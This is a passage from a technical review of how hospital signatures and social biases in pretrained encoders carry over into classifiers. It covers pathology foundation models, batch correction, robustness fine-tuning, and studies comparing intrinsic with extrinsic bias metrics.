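which is positive when biology matters more than hospital. The median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders. Even Virchow2, which shared the highest median, had a zero or negative margin for 13% of patches. A good average can therefore hide a group of images for which the hospital still dominates.

### When hospital and diagnosis are correlated

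PathoROB tests whether classifiers use the signature by fitting linear probes on frozen features from training sets in which the correlation between hospital and diagnosis (Cramér's V) ranges from 0 to 1. The total number of images and the numbers per class and per hospital stay the same, and hospital does not predict diagnosis in the test data, so a fall in accuracy indicates reliance on the hospital. In one case BIFOLD describes, the classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

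In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers trained tumour classifiers on 30,000 patches from Radboud and Utrecht, the two hospitals in the Camelyon data (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*). With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, linear heads were over 90% accurate. When all the tumour patches came from Radboud and all the normal ones from Utrecht, accuracy fell below 50%, and for some encoders below 20%.

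This test was deliberately harsh. All the tumour patches in the test data came from Utrecht and all the normal ones from Radboud, so a classifier that used only the hospital would score 0%. The same classifier would score 50% on PathoROB's balanced two-class test data, so the two experiments' results are not directly comparable.

Accuracy had already dropped considerably when one training patch in six contradicted the correlation, even though there were 5,000 of these minority patches. Kömen and colleagues took 2,500 patches from each slide, so all 5,000 came from just two slides. A head may fit these exceptions by recognising the two slides, much as it can memorise individual minority photographs. The benefit of minority examples therefore probably depends on the number of independent slides rather than the number of patches.

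The experiment also distinguishes how clearly an encoder represents the hospital from how much a classifier uses that information. The hospital was generally easier to identify from the features of newer encoders such as Virchow and UNI than from those of older ones, yet the newer encoders' tumour classifiers performed slightly better at intermediate correlations between hospital and tumour label. Their tumour features may have been better, which would make the classifier head less likely to rely on the hospital.

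Correlations also affect whole-slide classifiers. Grisi and colleagues compared four encoders that combine a slide's patches into a single set of features, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Averaged over all correlation strengths, the classifiers lost 6.5% of their above-chance accuracy with MOOZY, 7.8% with PRISM, 18.9% with TITAN and 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, instead kept six patch encoders frozen and trained the component that combines the patches. They used four datasets of skin, breast and lung tissue, each with slides from two centres. Their score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy as V rises from 0 to 1, which amounts to an average over all correlation strengths. With the simpler of two ways of combining patches, the results included:

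| Encoder | Skin tumours | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer type | Lung cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2-h | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| KAIKO | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

CONCH and KEEP were pretrained on images and text, and both scored much higher than the other four encoders at distinguishing types of breast and lung cancer. But KEEP had the lowest score of the six encoders on lymph nodes, so pretraining with text doesn't guarantee a high score. The score also combines robustness with ordinary accuracy, so a low value may partly reflect a task that the encoder handles badly even without a correlation.

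Within each column, only the encoder differs; the slides and training method are the same. This is good evidence that the choice of encoder affects how well a classifier handles a correlated cue. Like the earlier comparisons of released encoders, this one doesn't show what in pretraining causes the difference.

Staining differences seem less harmful when they are not tied to the diagnosis. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several, including UNI2-h and Virchow, were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

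### Correcting the images or the features

The most common remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts each image's colours to match a reference. Kömen and colleagues tried two standard methods, Reinhard and Macenko. After normalisation, linear probes still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on Camelyon for most encoders. Tumour classifiers trained on correlated data improved, but they remained far less accurate than those trained on balanced data, and still did worse than guessing when the correlation was perfect. Matching colours doesn't remove other parts of the signature, such as sharpness and slice thickness.

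Batch correction changes the features instead. A popular method, ComBat, estimates how each hospital shifts and rescales the features, then reverses those changes. A simple version shows the difficulty. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue, and hospital A's scanner adds 3 to it. Tumours make up 90% of the images from A and 10% of those from B, so the hospital averages are 3.9 and 0.1. We then subtract each hospital's average from its own images:

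| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | 0.1 |
| Normal, hospital A | 3 | −0.9 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | 0.9 |
| Normal, hospital B | 0 | −0.1 |

The subtraction has removed the scanner's effect but also part of the disease signal, so a tumour from A is now only slightly above normal tissue from B. If A had supplied only tumours and B only normal tissue, every image would end up at 0. ComBat can take known diagnoses into account when it estimates hospital effects, but it can't separate hospital effects from disease effects if each hospital supplies only one diagnosis.

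The evidence on ComBat is mixed. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* called it a promising way to reduce hospital effects in pathology features. Carretero and colleagues found that it lowered their score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, dataset and training method, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. CONCH gained 7.8 points on lymph nodes with one method of combining patches, while KEEP lost 8.5 points on breast cancer types.

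*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports that ComBat reduced a classifier's AUC from 0.81 to 0.72. It attributes the drop to an encoder that had already learned to ignore differences between hospitals. But the AUC would also fall if ComBat had removed useful information about the disease, as in the example.

PathoROB's developers were more positive about such corrections, which BIFOLD says substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors without eliminating it. Ebbert and Della Corte report that even stain normalisation and batch correction together did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

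### Fine-tuning against the signature

A more recent approach changes the encoder. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders to make their features less sensitive to scanners and stains, without training them for any particular diagnosis. The mean PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every encoder's index increased. The last column of the table gives linear probes' average score on a separate tissue-classification benchmark.

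| Encoder | Mean index | Index on Camelyon | Linear-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.54 → 0.90 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.94 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.02 → 0.70 | 79.3 → 80.7 |
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.24 | 80.2 → 79.8 |

Predictions of gene activity also improved for nine of the ten encoders, and the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks rose for all ten, from 54.9 to 56.6 overall. Most overall scores support Filiot and colleagues' report of no trade-off between robustness and performance, but linear-probe scores fell slightly for four encoders.

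All four authors work at Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned encoders, and one is also at the Technical University of Munich. Their paper does not explain the training procedure. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that, as of September 2026, outsiders could therefore neither reproduce the procedure nor apply it to other encoders.

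That paper describes SPECTRA, an open method that uses a dataset in which one laboratory prepared neighbouring slices of the same tissue with 13 staining protocols and scanned each with seven scanners. The encoder receives a patch with one stain and scanner, and has to find the matching location among 900 patches that all share another stain and scanner. Recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help it choose between them, so it has to rely on the tissue. In ordinary self-supervised pretraining, by contrast, a shared stain or scanner makes matching easier.

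SPECTRA raised the mean index of each of seven encoders by 0.05 to 0.37, and most ended up near 0.9. It changed the encoders through small added matrices and needed only 100 to 200 training steps. The index gains are somewhat optimistic because the developers also used the index to decide when to stop training. But they did not use gene activity or the 38 whole-slide tasks to make that decision, and average scores on both also rose for every encoder.

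The clearest losses were on a classification dataset drawn from TCGA, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each code for a sample's source stands for one combination of institution and cancer type, so recognising the source can help on an ordinary test set. The scores may have fallen because the classifiers stopped using this shortcut or because the encoders lost useful information about the tissue, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The classifiers' confidence also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders.

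SPECTRA targets the hospital signal directly and uses no diagnoses, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on a diagnosis may strengthen that signal if it predicts the label. Both studies measured robustness with the index and tested performance on standard tasks, but neither trained classifiers on data with a planted correlation between hospital and diagnosis. That would be the most direct test of whether classifiers inherit less of the shortcut from the new encoders.

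### Signatures of individual slides

Features can also reveal which slide a patch came from. Ebbert and Della Corte studied this with PANDA-PLUS-Bench, which contains nine prostate biopsy slides from nine patients. All the slides come from Radboud, so the benchmark can't measure differences between hospitals. A nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features labels small areas of tissue as benign or as one of three cancer grades.

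Accuracy across seven encoders ranged from 71.5% to 79.6% when training and test patches came from the same slide. It ranged from 47.2% to 59.7% when classifiers were trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth, a drop of 20 to 27 points for every encoder. Classifiers could also identify which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

The gap probably overstates the effect of slide signatures, because the slides contain different mixes of grades. By the published patch counts, always guessing a slide's most common grade would be right 55% of the time on average, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common grade in the whole dataset. This accounts for a gap of 9 points without any use of the images. Several encoders did hardly better on new slides than always guessing the dataset's most common grade. Real differences between patients'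 tumours may explain some of the remaining gap.

HistoEncoder, the only encoder trained specifically on prostate tissue, made it easiest to identify the source slide but also had the highest accuracy on new slides. This is weak evidence because it comes from only nine slides, but the newer encoders showed a similar pattern with hospitals.

### Chest X-rays

Research on chest X-ray encoders has focused more on patients' sex and race than on hospitals, although the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP relied on annotations that differed between sources. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker et al., 2023) reported racial and sex-related bias in a released encoder. Sex and race are harder to treat purely as shortcuts than the scanner is, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

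The method used to adapt an encoder also affects bias. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares several methods for detecting pneumonia with one encoder, MedImageInsight. Linear probing produced more bias than text prompts, while nearest-neighbour classification and fine-tuning through small added matrices produced less bias than either. Since the encoder was the same throughout, its pretraining alone can't explain the differences.

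*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) studied small classifiers on frozen features from two public X-ray datasets. It used a method called LEACE to remove all demographic information that a linear classifier could read from the features. Nonlinear probes could still recover some of this information, so a nonlinear classifier might still use it. The paper leaves open whether its conclusions apply to fine-tuning the whole encoder.

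## Whether bias measured in the encoder predicts bias in the finished model

Bias scores for encoders have so far been poor predictors of bias in the systems built on them. Most studies find weak or inconsistent correlations between the two, especially when the systems have had a lot of further training. Choosing the encoder with the lowest score therefore may not produce the least biased system.

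A typical study measures the bias of several pretrained models, which many papers call intrinsic bias. The researchers then build the same system on each model, with the same data and settings, and measure the bias of the finished systems, which they call extrinsic bias. They then correlate the two sets of scores. Unlike a planting experiment, this design uses biases that the models already have. But most of the scores concern gender, race or religion, and some measure unequal performance between groups, not reliance on a cue.

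### Ten CLIP models and two tasks

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, scored 29 versions of CLIP that differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training. One score measured how unevenly a model succeeded, across groups of people, at ranking the right caption for a photograph among its top five. The other, MaxSkew, uses pictures of faces and descriptions that mention no group, such as "a smart person". It takes the 1,000 faces that best match a description and finds the group with the largest value of

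log(share of the 1,000 faces / share of all the faces).

If women make up half of all the faces but 75% of the best matches, their value is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Ramos and colleagues built finished systems only on ten CLIP encoders with similar accuracy, between 60% and 65%, to avoid confusing bias with general quality. Each system answered questions about images and wrote captions. It connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model through a small two-layer network, which was the only part trained. The researchers compared the systems' performance between groups and measured how far the answers and captions exaggerated links between groups and content in the data.

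Ramos and colleagues ran 28 correlation tests, covering different combinations of encoder score, system score and attribute. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between an encoder's bias across ethnicities and the finished system's bias across skin tones. Most of the others were weak, and no score, task or attribute gave consistently strong correlations.

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, though. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find a statistically significant correlation only about three times in ten. Even an observed correlation of 0 would be compatible with true values between roughly −0.6 and 0.6.

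The encoder scores also depended on which images the researchers used. They grouped photographs that all 29 models treated as similar into five clusters, which showed sports, music, guitars, people walking and watermarks. For gender, a model's bias on watermarked pictures had a rank correlation of 0.59 with its overall bias, while the correlations for the other four clusters were between −0.12 and 0.29. The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a cluster could contain as few as 100 images.

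Ramos and colleagues think the finished systems have similar biases because they all adapt to the same frozen language model. To test this, they computed the similarity of every pair of images within each model, then compared these lists of similarities between models. Average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. They conclude that the remaining differences in bias are mostly due to chance.

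This evidence is indirect. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little. The rise could therefore partly mean that the connecting networks place all images close together. A more direct test would be to build several systems on one CLIP model with different random seeds. If the explanation is right, their bias scores should vary about as much as those of systems built on different CLIP models.

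Biases seem to carry over more readily when the system isn't trained further. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined models such as CLIP on finding images from text and text from images, which they can do without retraining. It found that biases in the features reached the search results.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that social biases a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. They altered a single model, RoBERTa, instead of comparing many, and fine-tuned each version on two tasks.

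In one task, the classifier predicted a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The encoder score for an occupation was how much more likely RoBERTa was to predict "she" than "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". The classifier's bias was the ratio between its success rates on women's and men's biographies, with gender taken from the original pronouns. In the other task, the classifier detected toxic comments. For each of 50 terms for social groups, Steed and colleagues measured how negatively RoBERTa completed sentences about the group and how often the classifier wrongly flagged comments that mentioned it.

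The encoder and classifier bias scores correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across group terms. But RoBERTa's pretraining text and the fine-tuning data probably contain many of the same stereotypes, which could produce such correlations even if the classifier inherited no bias from the encoder. Steed and colleagues therefore changed the starting weights and kept the fine-tuning data the same.

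The biography classifier showed little sign of inheriting bias from its encoder. A network trained from random starting weights showed almost the same pattern of bias as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93 across occupations, so it must have learned that pattern from the biographies. SentDebias, which removes directions associated with gender from the features, reduced the encoder's bias score as intended, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

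A regression across all the altered models gave a similar result. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of success rates. Reducing RoBERTa's preference for one pronoun by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For toxic comments, a difference of one standard deviation in encoder score was associated with a 3.7% higher rate of false alarms, and a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with a 6.3% higher rate.

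But the toxicity task also provides good evidence of inheritance. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of the group terms from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's pattern of bias hardly changed. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93, compared with only 0.09 without pretraining. They suggest that RoBERTa had already learned from the web how people use words such as "gay". As with the yellow square, fine-tuning then had no examples that could correct the response.

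Balancing men's and women's biographies within each occupation did little to reduce the pretrained model's bias. The patterns of bias before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues report that the gaps also stayed fairly stable in size, which the correlation alone would not show. Balancing may have worked less well here than for eye bags in portraits because balancing the counts does not change what the biographies say about men and women.

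An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), had more success with changes to the encoder. It fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that reduced bias, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the model on a new task without that objective. It reports that the reduction in bias carried over to the new task. Training the encoder to be less biased may change more of what it has learned than deleting a few directions from its features.

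### Scores that measure different things

The first systematic comparison used word embeddings, an older kind of encoder that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied the most popular encoder score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, it computes

average cosine similarity of w to career words − average cosine similarity of w to family words.

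The test then compares the totals for male and female words and divides the difference by a standard deviation. Versions of the test also exist for other pairs of concepts.

To get a wide range of WEAT scores, the researchers made the embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving particular words closer together or further apart. They then trained neural networks on the frozen embeddings to detect hate speech or to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias in task performance. The clearest positive correlation was on the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, while fastText, the other embedding method, showed none.

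WEAT and the task often measured different biases. For example, a link between women and family has little obvious connection to whether a classifier misses hate speech against women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the task data. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of 0, the F1 score on pronouns differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and unstereotypical cases.

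Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, found a similar effect in 19 language models. In their main comparison of sentiment and toxicity scores, 11 of 24 correlations were positive and 13 were negative, about what would be expected by chance. They then recalculated one encoder score, CEAT, using toxic and non-toxic words instead of unpleasant and pleasant ones, to match the toxicity tasks. The table gives CEAT's correlations before and after this change.

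| Finished task | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

When the measures were matched, eight of the nine correlations rose and none fell. The largest, 0.91, was for text that the models generated without fine-tuning. For the two detection tasks, where Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the models, no correlation exceeded 0.49. Further training therefore still seems to weaken the relationship between bias in the encoder and bias in the finished model, even with matched measures.

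The choice of test data can also create or remove a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an encoder score that had correlated strongly with bias in finished models when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When they computed the encoder score on a different dataset, the correlation almost vanished (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on biographies and found that some encoder scores correlated strongly with the classifiers' bias while others did not.

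Different bias scores can even give opposite directions of bias for the same encoder. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) applied three scores to 13 models. One score showed ALBERT's base version linking occupations to women more strongly than any other model did, while another showed it linking occupations significantly to men. None of the scores reliably predicted how much better a model guessed the words men chose to complete a sentence than the words women chose.

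They also explain why bias about a group need not harm members of that group. Suppose people in the south often use the word "northern" in complaints, while northerners never use it. A classifier of positive and negative comments will learn to associate "northern" with negative comments. Removing this association makes the classifier less accurate for southerners and doesn't change its accuracy for northerners.

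### Prompted and instruction-tuned models

More recent work on large language models has found much higher correlations. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure of bias with and without a task prompt, as *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) had done. For each of 40 occupations, the measure is the difference between how often a model picks that occupation as the referent of a male pronoun and how often it does so for a female pronoun. Biases with and without a task prompt had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models.

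These correlations compare occupations within one model. They show that a model which links nurses with women before prompting still does so afterwards, but not that a more biased model makes a more biased system. Averages over occupations, ignoring the direction of the bias, allow a rough comparison between models:

| Model | No task prompt | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |
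| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |

The least biased model stayed the least biased, but the order of the other three changed. Four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Sivakumar and colleagues also measured bias in two models before and after instruction tuning, and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across occupations. The weights did change here, so this is closer to a test of inheritance. But Llama 3 8B's stereotypes matched US employment statistics, and any two models that had learned those statistics would have similar biases, even if neither came from the other. The correlation between unrelated models would be a useful control.

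The swapping experiment by Itzhak and colleagues separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training, and it shows that an encoder can pass on a bias that is not detectable in the encoder itself. Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 had almost no belief bias on valid arguments, with scores of 0.04 and −0.03. The versions their developers tuned and released scored −0.32 and 0.50. The direction of this bias still followed the pretrained model after the swap, so the difference came from pretraining, although it appeared only after further training.

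The debate was still open in 2026. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that a model's score can change while its behaviour on a task does not. Judging by its title, the paper also reports a negative result of its own.

### How weak correlations could hide a real effect

Planting experiments show that pretraining can cause bias in finished classifiers, so the weak correlations need an explanation. Noise in the scores is an obvious candidate. Let R₁ and R₂ be the shares of the variation in the two scores that reflect real differences between models. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is about

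true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

If both measures had a reliability of 0.4 (R₁ = R₂ = 0.4), a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.32. The disagreements between image clusters and between word tests suggest that reliabilities this low are plausible.

Encoder scores also don't measure how the classifier uses the features. WEAT and MaxSkew depend only on the encoder, so they are the same whether or not the head for a new task uses the biased features.

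A narrow spread of bias among models would weaken correlations further. If the true correlation were 0.6, halving the spread of encoder biases alone would reduce it to 0.35. In the contests between 37 text features, probes on different language models ranked the features almost identically. Comparing such similar models would show little, even if each one strongly influences the classifiers built on it. A wider spread could also explain why Sivakumar and colleagues found such high correlations across occupations, which differ much more than models do.

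An experiment on image-text models is consistent with encoder bias having an effect that some measures miss. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) further pretrained several models on captions in which words such as "woman" were replaced with words such as "person". After fine-tuning, the models showed no consistent change in how much they amplified gender bias in the data, but performance gaps between groups generally narrowed on question answering and image-text search. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the narrowing may partly be chance.

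### How the effect could be too small to matter

The opposite reading is that pretraining does influence bias, but differences between ordinary encoders are too small to matter after fine-tuning. The best evidence comes from the biographies, where removing pretraining hardly altered the pattern of bias, even though this is a far larger change than switching between two released models. That result doesn't depend on encoder scores, so noise in them can't explain it. It also agrees with the finding that classifiers built on different image encoders became equally biased once there were enough portraits to train them.

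Planting experiments use unusually strong correlations, so they can show that a cause exists without showing that it explains much of the difference between the models people choose from. Even if an effect is real, existing scores are of little use for choosing an encoder if they can't detect it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore recommend measuring bias in the finished application.

However, this reading fits best when the target data are plentiful and contain the cue. The biography dataset had over 400,000 examples, and when Steed and colleagues removed the group terms from the toxicity data, the influence of pretraining was easy to see. The reading fits frozen encoders less well, since the choice of frozen encoder made a large difference in the pathology comparison by Carretero and colleagues. None of the studies of social bias above tested a linear head on frozen features. The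 work on CLIP and word embeddings kept the encoder frozen but trained a nonlinear network on top, which could learn to ignore information that a linear head would use.
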